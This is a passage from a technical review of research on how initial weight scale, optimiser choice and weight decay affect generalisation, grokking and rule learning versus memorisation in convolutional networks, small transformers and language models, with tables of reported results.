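About two thirds of the drop happened between scales of 0.1 and 1.0, so even the default scale lost 17.5 points under this recipe. The gap between the best and worst scales was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam used no weight decay here, so weight decay can't explain its advantage. Momentum cut SGD's gap from 22.8 to 10.9 points at a batch size of 16, but barely reduced it at 128.

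These accuracies come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. With Adam and a batch size of 16, that was around epoch six, when training accuracy was still about 95%, so not all of those networks had fitted their training data. The contrast between optimisers doesn't depend on this choice of epoch. At epoch 300, with a batch size of 128, Adam's validation accuracy was 88.5% from the smallest initialisation scale and 86.3% from the largest, while SGD's was 85.6% and 61.2%.

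Batch normalisation suggests why the optimiser matters so much. If the weights feeding a batch-normalised unit are 25 times larger, the unit's output stays the same, but the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is 25 times smaller. An SGD step is then 25 times smaller and acts on weights 25 times larger, so it changes their direction about 625 times less. An Adam step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so it changes their direction only about 25 times less. With plain SGD, large initial weights therefore have much the same effect as a very low learning rate.

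### More epochs, larger steps and weight decay

Das and colleagues tested whether longer training would close the gap by training networks from five of the scales for 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001. The gap was 21.9 points at a batch size of 16, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs, and it stayed at about 26 points at a batch size of 128.

This check used a single seed, and it may be weaker evidence about long training than it seems. The accuracies again come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which in the 300-epoch SGD runs at these batch sizes came within the first 60 epochs on average. If the same happened in the long runs, the accuracies compared were measured before most of the extra training took place. Better evidence comes from measuring, at every epoch, how steeply validation accuracy changed with the starting scale. With plain SGD this dependence stayed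 almost constant for 300 epochs, while with Adam, AdamW and Muon it fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

SGD did lose its dependence on scale when Das and colleagues changed the recipe. They varied the learning rate and the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that acts like weight decay under plain SGD. At a batch size of 128, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Initial learning rate | No L2 | L2 of 0.001 | L2 of 0.005 |
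|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Most of these figures come from a single seed, but the differences are far larger than ordinary variation between seeds. Closing the gap also raised accuracy. Networks started at the default scale reached 67.5% test accuracy with the weakest recipe and 88.2% with a learning rate of 0.01 and an L2 strength of 0.005.

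Smaller batches also narrowed the gap. At a learning rate of 0.1 without L2, the gap was 4.5 points with a batch size of 16, although average training accuracy was only 90.8%.

Das and colleagues erased the difference with a standard, well-tuned recipe. They trained for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and data augmentation. At a batch size of 128, networks initialised at σ = 0.1 and σ = 2.5 both averaged 94.2%. Das and colleagues tested only these two extremes, so the result doesn't rule out a small difference at scales in between. With a batch size of 16, some runs at both scales nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered.

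Data augmentation alone reduced the gap from 26.5 to 18.9 points at the low learning rate. Part of the remaining gap reflects unfinished training, because the networks that started at σ = 2.5 reached only 76.2% training accuracy. Depth caused a similar problem. With SGD and a batch size of 128, a 56-layer ResNet that started at σ = 2.5 reached about 61% training accuracy and 47% test accuracy, so the large initialisation mainly prevented it from learning the training data.

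### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three running totals, or clocks, one for each way of erasing the start:

- **Noise in SGD:** (1/b) · Σ η²
- **L2 regularisation:** λ · Σ η
- **Adaptive methods such as Adam:** Σ η

Here b is the batch size, η the learning rate at each step, and λ the strength of the regularisation. The sums run over all training steps.

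A network with two weights, a and w, and output a·w·x shows how the effect of a bad start can survive training. Kunin's balance between the layers, here δ = a² − w², stays constant as long as the steps are infinitely small. Suppose a starts at 2 and w at 1, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. Then δ starts at 3 and is still 3 when the network fits the example. At that point a² + w² is about 3.6, compared with 2 from a balanced start (δ = 0).

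Steps of ordinary size change the balance slightly. The first step takes a to 2 − η and w to 1 − 2η, which lowers the balance by 3η², or three millionths when η = 0.001. Such changes depend on the square of the slope, so they shrink as the network fits its data more closely. While some error remains, small random batches add noise to the slopes, which makes the changes larger. The average square of this noise is proportional to 1/b, which is why the first clock contains η²/b.

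L2 regularisation multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the balance shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2λ·Ση). The same exponential decay removes starting weights in directions the data do not affect.

Adam moves both weights by roughly equal amounts, even though their slopes differ. If both fall by the step size η, the balance drops by 2η, or 0.002, nearly 700 times as much as with gradient descent. The step size affects how fast the balance can change, but not whether it rises or falls. If the target were 3 instead of 1, both weights would rise and the same step would increase the balance.

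The clocks match much of the evidence. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, the noise clock reaches only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, ignoring the gradual fall in the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reaches 4.7, and the accuracy gap falls to 9.7 points.

Two recipes with the same value on the L2 clock had similar gaps. At a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.01 both give a value of 0.94, and their gaps were 17.4 and 18.5 points. At a clock value of 4.7, the gap was 0.9 points. The relationship was less consistent across batch sizes, since one recipe with a batch size of 16 reached 7.5 and still had a gap of 2.8 points.

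Training with Adam erased less of the effect of a bad start when batches were large, because it took fewer steps. In a fixed number of epochs, a batch size of 256 allows one sixteenth as many steps as a batch size of 16. The gap left by the bad start rose from 1.6 points at batch size 16 to 5.3 points at 256.

Das and colleagues offer the clocks as a way to organise their results, and they prove the underlying statements only for small linear networks. Their experiments cover one data set and one family of convolutional networks, all with normalisation layers. They varied only a single multiplier for all the initial weights, not the balance between layers or the shape of the weight distribution. Networks that reach the same accuracy may also have learned different functions.

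Within those limits, Das and colleagues conclude that designing an initialisation purely to improve accuracy has little benefit once training includes enough regularisation. The initialisation matters more when training uses small steps, large batches and no weight decay.

### Grokking as late erasure

Some of the networks trained with Adam kept improving on validation data after they had fitted their training data. With the largest starting scale and a batch size of 256, they first passed 99.5% training accuracy after eight epochs, when validation accuracy was 78.7%. By epoch 300, validation accuracy had risen to 86.1%. Grokking is a far more extreme version of this delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

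In 2022, Power and colleagues first described grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, in networks learning arithmetic. A common example is modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 90 + 10 is 3 modulo 97. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced grokking with a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums modulo 97. After a million steps of gradient descent, training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was still close to random guessing. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

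Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, showed that oversized starting weights can produce the same delay on ordinary data. They multiplied every starting weight by a constant and trained on small data sets:

- **MNIST digits.** A three-layer network trained on 1,000 images from enlarged weights fitted them quickly, but its test accuracy rose much later.
- **Film reviews.** With weights six times the usual size, a network that classified 1,000 reviews as positive or negative fitted them within 100 steps and began to generalise only around step 1,000.
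- **Molecules.** A network started at three times the usual size learned to predict a property of small molecules. Its test loss dropped sharply only after about 10,000 steps.

The standard starting scale did not produce this delay on any of these tasks. Liu and colleagues also found that more training data reduces or removes the delay. These cases are therefore artificial, but they show that starting scale can cause grokking without any special property of arithmetic.

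Their explanation uses the weight norm. Networks with a large norm can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalise badly, while good solutions cluster around a smaller norm, w_c. A network that starts at a large norm w₀ fits the data there and then stays put, unless something shrinks its weights. If weight decay of strength γ does all the shrinking, the time needed is about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

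For a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a norm that starts at three times w_c, this gives about 1,100 steps. Reducing the weight decay to 0.1 increases that to about 11,000.

In a toy problem where one small network learned to copy another, the learner generalised quickly with or without weight decay when its initial weights were half the usual scale. At twice the usual scale, it generalised quickly with strong decay, slowly with weak decay, and not at all without decay. The predicted link between delay and weight decay also held over about two orders of magnitude for a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) trained on modular addition. On MNIST, however, a network with weak weight decay generalised sooner than predicted. The molecule network was trained without weight decay, so something else in training must have helped it to generalise.

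### Why the change can be sudden

Lyu and colleagues point out that this account is incomplete. Rescaling all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network never changes which class has the largest output, so the network can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm. A smaller norm therefore can't by itself make a network generalise, but it can change how the network learns.

Their proof shows how. Suppose the weights start at scale α and weight decay has strength λ. As long as the weights are large, training is lazy, and the decay merely shrinks the weights to about α · e^(−λt) without turning them. This scale falls to 1 at

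t ≈ (1/λ) · ln α

Around that time the lazy regime ends, and training starts to move toward a solution that classifies every example by a wide margin with a small weight norm. For very large α, the network behaves like its fixed-kernel version until just before this time and has reached the wide-margin solution just after it. If the two solutions have very different test accuracies, accuracy changes suddenly.

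The wait grows only logarithmically with the initial weight scale α. Multiplying α by ten adds 2.3/λ units of time, which would be about 11.5 million steps at the modular-addition experiment's learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001. The experimental effects were in the predicted direction. Enlarging the starting weights by up to 100 times delayed the jump in test accuracy, and stronger weight decay brought it forward until the decay became too strong for the network to fit its data. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually.

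The proof assumes infinitely small steps, a network whose initial output is zero, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It covers the limit of very large α and very small λ. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) uses a different approach but describes a similar process, with a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and then a slow drift towards the rich one.

Erasing the effect of the start can also hurt generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a data set on which the lazy solution generalises better. Their network reached perfect training and test accuracy early, then suddenly lost much of its test accuracy later in training. They call this misgrokking, and it is the same transition as grokking, but on a problem that suits large initial weights.

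### Grokking with no weight decay and a growing norm

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also attribute grokking to a late change from lazy to rich training, but argue that weight decay and a falling weight norm are not essential. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while the norm increased.

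In one problem simple enough to analyse, the correct output is half the square of a particular combination of D inputs, which the network has to discover. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100. When the number of examples is between these two, a network that starts lazy first fits its training data using its random features and generalises poorly, then generalises well once its features change.

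This implies three conditions for grokking:

- the starting features suit the task poorly
- there are enough examples to generalise, but not so many that the training and test losses fall together
- the network starts lazy but eventually learns features

Kumar and colleagues tested the last condition by multiplying the network's output by a constant without changing its starting weights. A large multiplier lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and a small one removed it. Adjusting the multiplier also eliminated grokking in a small transformer trained on modular addition, and gave similar control over grokking on MNIST. They argue that a large starting norm causes grokking by making training lazy, and that other ways of making training lazy cause it equally well.

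*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, which smaller starting weights, a smaller output multiplier or larger targets can remove. If that is right, correcting the start takes less compute than waiting for training to erase its effect.

### Does the weight norm set the delay?

The weight norm might still control the delay in networks where it does fall. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the norm fixed. They trained a small network without normalisation layers on addition modulo 59, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. In ordinary training, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 55, almost regardless of how much training data it had.

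They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. Once the network had memorised its training data, they rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. Each condition had 16 seeds, and the median times to reach 90% test accuracy were:

| Norm held at | Steps, learning rate 0.001 | Steps, learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
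| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked, meaning it generalised long after fitting the training data, at every weight norm tested, so grokking does not require a particular norm. But over most of the range, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the delay before generalisation. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 made the delay about 19 times longer, while an eightfold change in the learning rate changed it only by a factor of about two or three.

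Training for a fixed number of steps can hide late generalisation. At the lower learning rate, no network with its weight norm held at 71.0 had grokked by step 20,000, so an experimenter who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the high norm prevents generalisation.

Truong and colleagues found that the weight norm had to stay high or low to have much effect on when grokking occurred. When they started the network with smaller weights and then trained it freely, the norm returned to its usual path and grokking came no earlier. Rescaling the weights once, after memorisation, changed the delay before grokking by no more than about 15%.

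This seems to conflict with the experiments in which larger initial weights delayed grokking, but the strength of the weight decay probably explains the difference, because initial weights that fade within a small part of the run have little chance to influence the rest. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, decay alone halves a weight about every 700 steps, well within the 4,000 steps that grokking took. In Lyu's modular-addition experiment, halving takes about 3.5 million steps.

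The effect of holding the norm also depends on the architecture and the task. In a small transformer without normalisation, a 10% higher norm lengthened the delay before grokking nearly fivefold. With layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, holding any one group of weights at a higher norm lengthened the delay at most about twofold. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few chosen bits contain an even or odd number of ones, a high norm had no effect beyond what weak weight decay produced.

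These results suggest that the weight norm matters when it sets the size of the network's output, which fits Kumar's experiments with output multipliers. They don't show that the norm causes grokking in general, and Truong and colleagues themselves cite several counterexamples. Golechha (2024) observed grokking on MNIST and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the norm often grew as the network generalised.

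*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle et al., 2025) calls the causal link between norm and delay unclear, and argues that the size of each update relative to the weights matters instead. In the fixed-norm runs on modular addition, however, changing the learning rate had much less effect than changing the norm, which is evidence against this as a full explanation for that task.

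### Competing circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Varma and colleagues, gives the starting weights a smaller role. It describes a network as containing two circuits, or groups of weights that work together. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly. The other computes the general rule and forms slowly, but it produces equally strong outputs with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

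Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the weights needed for a general rule stay the same size. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than generalising. To test this, Varma and colleagues took small transformers that had already grokked and trained them further on fewer examples. Test accuracy collapsed once the data set fell below roughly the critical size, an effect they call ungrokking. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

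Ungrokking shows that training can erase a good start as well as a bad one. The grokked networks began this second stage with weights that computed the right rule, but they lost the rule because the new data and the weight decay favoured memorisation. In this account, the amount of data largely determines whether a network ends up generalising or memorising, while the starting weights can affect how long it takes to get there. The account depends on weight decay, so it can't explain why some networks grokked without it.

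### Separating the start from other causes

A long delay doesn't prove that the starting weights were bad. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model in which several causes of delay can vary separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful feature equal to εy, and d nuisance features of random noise. The model's output is

u · v · (useful feature) + w · (nuisance features)

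The nuisance weights w quickly fit much of the training data by chance. The useful feature is weak when ε is small, and its weights u and v grow in proportion to their own size, so its contribution θ = εuv rises slowly. Test accuracy becomes high only when θ is large enough to outweigh the noise.

For n training examples, with n larger than d, the time to reach a chosen test accuracy without weight decay is approximately

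T ≈ 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)) · ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

Here θ₀ is the starting value of θ, and δ is the value it must reach. A target of 95% with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features requires a δ of about 0.83. Changing one quantity at a time in the formula, or in its version with weight decay, gives:

| Setting | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.01, no weight decay | about 3,100 |
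| θ₀ reduced to 0.001 | about 4,250 |
| ε doubled to 0.02, same θ₀ | about 1,550 |
| 720 examples instead of 400 | about 510 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 | about 3,900 |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | never |

In this example, a start ten times weaker delays generalisation by about a third, and 80% more data makes it six times faster. Weight decay is not needed for grokking and lengthens the delay, because it holds back the useful feature. If there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance weights can fit the labels completely, and further training never makes the model generalise.

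Shrinking all the starting weights also lengthens the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model, whereas it shortened the delay in *Omnigrok*. In their model, training soon corrects the nuisance weights, and the delay depends on how strongly the starting weights already use the useful feature, which shrinking weakens. In *Omnigrok*, large starting weights kept the networks from forming useful features.

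According to the formula, if the start causes part of a delay, changing only θ₀ should change the delay in proportion to ln(1/θ₀). Gning and Dohmatob tested this on their model with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and no weight decay, and the measured times followed the predicted straight line.

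## Does the starting scale decide whether a transformer learns a rule or memorises?

The starting scale can decide whether a small transformer trained on an artificial task learns a rule or memorises, although weight decay and the learning rate can also affect the outcome. In one research group's experiments, networks with small starting weights tended to learn rules. A later study of a similar task found that networks with starting weights of about the standard size did so more reliably.

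### A task with two defensible answers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, in proportions computed from the tokens. A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position. The layer adds its output to the numbers already at each position. The model makes its final prediction from the last position.

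Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built a task from four operations, each with its own token, called an anchor. Anchor 1 adds 5, anchor 2 adds 1, anchor 3 subtracts 2 and anchor 4 subtracts 8. Every sequence has nine tokens, including two anchors in a row. The anchors act on the number just before them, called the key, and the other numbers are distractors. If the key is 23 and the anchors are 1 and 2, the answer is (23 + 5) + 1 = 29.

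Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs. In training, 14 of these follow the composition rule. The pair (3, 4) is a deliberate exception. Composing its operations gives x − 10, but its training labels are x − 6. The pair (4, 3) never appears in training.

Suppose a trained network receives the key x = 50 followed by anchors 4 and 3. If it has learned the four operations, it computes 50 − 8 = 42 and then 42 − 2 = 40, which is x − 10. If it has learned to treat (4, 3) as the same pair as (3, 4), it copies the exception and outputs 44, which is x − 6.

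The training data are consistent with both answers. The other five combinations of two different anchors appear in both orders, and the order never changes the result, so the data also support the rule that order doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues accept that (4, 3) has no natural target, and they measured how often networks gave each answer. They describe composing as reasoning and copying as memorising, but the task mainly tests which of two regularities a network extends to a new case.

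### The effect of scale and depth

They trained transformers with two to six layers and one attention head for 210 epochs. The starting weights had a standard deviation of d_in^(−γ), where d_in is the number of inputs to the layer. The standard scale is γ = 0.5, and a larger γ means smaller weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.17 at γ = 0.3, 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

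Networks that started with small weights tended to compose, while those that started with larger weights tended to copy the exception. Zhang and colleagues closely examined two-layer networks and found that the one with γ = 0.8 (smaller weights) composed and the one with γ = 0.5 (larger weights) copied. Deep networks that started with still larger weights scored below 90% even on pairs they had seen in training.

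These results describe what each scale makes possible more than what a typical run does. For each seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately, then averaged over three seeds. A scale could therefore score well on composing even if only one of the nine learning rates led to it.

They also trained the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on the same data. Four runs per setting showed the same trend over a narrower range of scales.

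### Why small weights might favour composing

The proposed explanation is that a network with tiny initial weights has little capacity at first and adds only as much as it needs to fit the data. Learning four operations and the one exception is enough to fit every training pair, whereas treating each pair as a unit, regardless of order, takes ten separate mappings. A network that starts with very large weights can fit each example individually without finding either pattern.

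The trained networks worked differently inside. In a composing network, the first layer carried the key to each anchor separately, and the second layer combined the two results. In a copying network, the first layer merged the two anchors, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) had nearly the same internal representation. The composing networks also showed condensation, and their number embeddings were arranged in numerical order.

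Such differences show how the two solutions work, but not that limited capacity caused them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in their follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. If networks with small starting weights tend to learn a few general operations, adding exceptions should slow them down. They changed the labels so that more and more pairs broke the composition rule. As exceptions accumulated, networks with smaller starting weights (γ = 0.8) took longer to fit the data, while those with larger ones (γ = 0.5) took about the same time throughout.

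### Starting scale and weight decay together

The follow-up also removed the exception and withheld both orders of the last pair, so a network had no odd label to copy. With a ten-layer GPT-2 and a weight decay of 0.01, shrinking the starting weights led to three phases:

- With the largest weights, the network did poorly on new sequences even when it had seen the anchor pair in training.
- At intermediate scales, it did well on familiar pairs but poorly on the withheld ones.
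- With the smallest weights, it did well on both.

Stronger weight decay also pushed networks towards the third phase. In the 2024 experiments, raising the learning rate or the weight decay made a three-layer network at the standard starting scale compose more often, so the starting scale doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

The effect of starting scale is harder to isolate on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported better generalisation on SCAN, which translates commands such as "turn left twice" into actions, and on COGS, which translates sentences into logical formulas. On COGS, two training recipes both passed 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence but differed clearly on new kinds. However, one recipe combined small starting weights with strong weight decay and the other combined large starting weights with weak decay, so either change could have caused the difference.

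One experiment varied only the starting scale, but its network was a convolutional image generator, not a transformer. The network learned to draw four of the eight possible combinations of size, colour and shape. It was then asked for a small red circle, which was not in its training data. It drew a triangle when its weights had started at the default scale, and a circle when they had started smaller.

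### Which tokens a network learns first

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, trained a two-layer transformer on a mix of rule-based and memorisation examples. Each input contained a key and two anchors. Ten of the anchors were "reasoning" tokens whose values the network had to add to the key, so 50 followed by 12 and 15 gave 77. Another ten were "memory" tokens, and each combination of a key and two memory tokens had a random answer that the network could only memorise.

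With γ = 0.3, the network learned the reasoning pairs and the memory pairs at about the same speed, and its loss on withheld reasoning pairs barely changed. With γ = 0.8, it learned the reasoning pairs much faster than the memory pairs, and its loss on withheld reasoning pairs fell too.

Yao and colleagues trace this to the first updates of the embeddings. Since the errors of a network with tiny weights at first depend only on the labels, the initial change in a token's embedding is proportional to

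how often the token appears × (distribution of its answers − uniform distribution)

multiplied by later weights that are the same for every token. Answers that go with anchor 11 average about 97, and those that go with anchor 20 average about 106, so the two embeddings soon separate. The answers for the memory tokens all come from one random distribution. Their embeddings therefore move in the same direction, and the network is slow to tell them apart.

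This suggests that small starting weights favour tokens whose answers have distinctive statistics, whether or not those tokens follow a rule. Yao and colleagues checked this with two tasks that required pure memorisation. In one, the random answers all came from the same range, while in the other the range depended on the key and the anchors. The network learned the second task much faster.

They also trained a GPT-2 on a mixture of logic puzzles and simple children's stories. It learned the puzzles faster, and the embeddings of puzzle tokens were more distinct from one another early in training. But this experiment compared two kinds of text, not two starting scales, and synthetic puzzles may be more predictable than stories.

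### A task on which moderate weights worked best

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) challenged the advice to start with small weights. In Ali's version of the task, each of eight anchors stands for a random permutation of 16 keys, which maps each key to one of the 16, with no two mapped to the same key. If one anchor maps 3 to 7 and another maps 7 to 2, the key 3 followed by those two anchors gives 2. The training set combined 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors with all 16 keys, for 720 examples. The other 19 pairs tested whether the network could compose the permutations.

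Ali writes the starting standard deviation as γ/√d_in. Here γ = 1 is the standard scale and a larger γ means larger weights, the reverse of the convention in the other papers. Ali trained two-layer transformers from 12 seeds per scale, with weight decay switched on for only a quarter of training:

| Ali's γ | Seeds above 50% on new pairs | Mean accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64.2% |
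| 0.7 | 12 of 12 | 85.4% |
| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 96.6% |

At γ = 0.5, some networks composed almost perfectly, but four scored only 18% to 27%. With the smaller weights, networks could still learn the rule, but less reliably.

Weight decay affected accuracy on new pairs at every starting scale. Without it, accuracy stayed between 13% and 17%. Moderate decay throughout training raised accuracy to as much as 90%, but too much decay lowered it again.

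### When weight decay acts

Ali then varied the timing of the weight decay. At γ = 0.8, each network trained for 20,000 steps. The total amount of decay was the same in every run that used any, and each result is an average over three seeds:

| Weight decay active | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15.1% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15.1% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93.1% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 73.5% |
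| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91.2% |

Ali calls the effective period a critical window and explains it with a simplified model in which a memorising part and a composing part grow at the same time. The memorising part's growth rate doesn't depend on the starting scale, while the composing part's is proportional to γ², so halving the starting weights makes the composing part grow four times more slowly. Once the network has memorised the training pairs, weight decay weakens the memorising part, which leaves errors for the composing part to correct. Weight decay before that point has no effect because it shrinks both parts equally.

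The measurements fit this account only partly. The theory predicts that decay after the window has no effect, but decay in the last quarter of training still gave 73.5%.

The early edge of the window is even harder to explain. Moving the start of the decay period from step 0 to step 100 raised mean accuracy to 60.7%, and moving it to step 400 raised it to 92.8%. A period from step 0 to 5,000 and one from step 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps, so they should work about equally well if decay in the first 400 steps had no effect. It is also unclear how decay in those steps could do harm, since at the learning rate and decay strength that Ali reports, it shrinks the weights by only about 0.5%. Each starting point had three or four seeds, so the sharp edge needs independent replication before anyone builds a training schedule around it.

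Later decay still worked better after some changes to the network and optimiser. Under SGD with momentum, decay in the second quarter of training gave 99% accuracy, compared with 32% for the first quarter. In four-layer transformers, the figures were about 50% and 10%.

The effect did not appear on two other tasks. On addition modulo 67, a transformer with constant weight decay generalised after about 700 steps, while one with decay only from 10% to 60% of the way through training needed about 3,500. On a version of SCAN that withheld most uses of the word "jump", a small transformer never got a complete test sequence right under any schedule. Ali concludes that timing matters only when the network can reach both a memorising and a composing solution.

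### Why the two sets of results differ

The experiments look similar but differ in almost every detail:

| | Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Ali |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Addition and subtraction | Random permutations |
| Training examples | 900,000 | 720 |
| Training steps | About 92,000 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Passes through the data | 210 | About 2,700 to 3,600 |
| A larger γ means | Smaller weights | Larger weights |
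| Standard scale | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
| Example of a scale that led to composing | γ = 0.8, about a sixth of the standard scale | γ = 1.1, slightly above the standard scale |

Ali and Zhang define γ differently, so comparing their values directly would be misleading. For a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's range from 0.5 to 1.1 corresponds to 0.67 down to 0.48 in Zhang's notation. Ali's 12-seed comparison used weights no smaller than half the standard size, so it did not test the much smaller weights with which Zhang's two-layer network composed.

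In the addition task, all the operations share a structure, so a network can place the numbers in order and treat each anchor as a step along the line. Random permutations have no such shared structure, so even a network that composes them must memorise eight separate tables.

The formula from Yao and colleagues suggests why this could matter. In Ali's training set, every pair of anchors appears with all 16 keys, and a permutation maps those keys to all 16 possible answers. Each anchor's answers are therefore spread evenly over the keys, as they are for the memory tokens. Small starting weights should then give the anchors no early advantage on Ali's task, even though it has a rule to learn. Training on both kinds of operation at the same scales would test this inference from the formula.

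Differences in tuning may also contribute. Zhang's team searched over learning rates and reported the best results, while Ali used the same learning rate at every scale. Because Adam's steps don't shrink with the weights, the networks that started smaller in Ali's study changed faster relative to their starting weights. Tuning the learning rate for these networks, or training longer, might have made some of the failed seeds succeed.

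Ali's results are good evidence that smaller starting weights are not always better for learning rules. They don't overturn the finding on arithmetic, because Ali did not repeat that task. Both sides relied mostly on very small networks, and most of Ali's experiments used networks with only two layers of width 64.

### Tests on natural text

Zhang's group also trained GPT-2 Medium (roughly 350 million parameters) on 40 billion tokens of real text. Smaller starting weights gave lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens on computer code from GitHub, but only after about 30 billion when the data also included Wikipedia. The group sees this as a sign that small starting weights suit reasoning, but code and encyclopaedia articles differ in many ways besides how much reasoning they involve.

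Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, which shares authors with the earlier papers. They trained language models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics, and compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 in Zhang's notation. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the starting standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.0005.

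The smaller weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in the smallest model but by only 0.003 in the largest. Hang and colleagues blame two standard components of the architecture for the shrinking gain. One is the normalisation step, which divides a signal by

√(mean square of the signal + ε)

The constant ε, usually 0.00001, prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and a width of 2,048, the mean square of the signal starts at about 0.00000024, far smaller than ε, so the signal comes out at about 0.15 instead of 1. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the largest model's loss by about 0.038 at γ = 1, but by only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

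The other component is attention. Transformers tend to give a large share of it to the first token, and smaller starting weights made this worse. Adding a gate that can turn down the output of each attention head lowered the loss by a further 0.047 at γ = 1, compared with 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

With both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored as follows on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
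|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 22.5% | 25.0% |

The gain on TriviaQA, which depends heavily on remembered facts, was about as large as the gains on mathematics and larger than the gain on BBH. This doesn't fit a simple trade-off in which small starting weights improve reasoning but weaken memory. Training also used each text only once, so the better scores may come from faster learning rather than a more general solution to the same data.

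Shrinking the weights further made the loss worse. Each transformer layer adds its output to the signal it receives. The researchers estimate that these additions together start at about d^(1−γ) times the size of the embeddings, where d is the network's width. At a width of 2,048, this ratio is 45 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 1.2. Beyond γ = 1, the layers therefore hardly change their input at first.

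Small starting weights may also need a longer warm-up, the early period of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared starting standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.02 in a language model with 210 million parameters. The smaller weights did significantly worse with a short warm-up and benefited from a longer one. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) reports that adjusting γ and weight decay together improved language models across a range of model and data sizes, but because both changed at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the starting scale.

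## How much does test accuracy vary when only the random seed changes?

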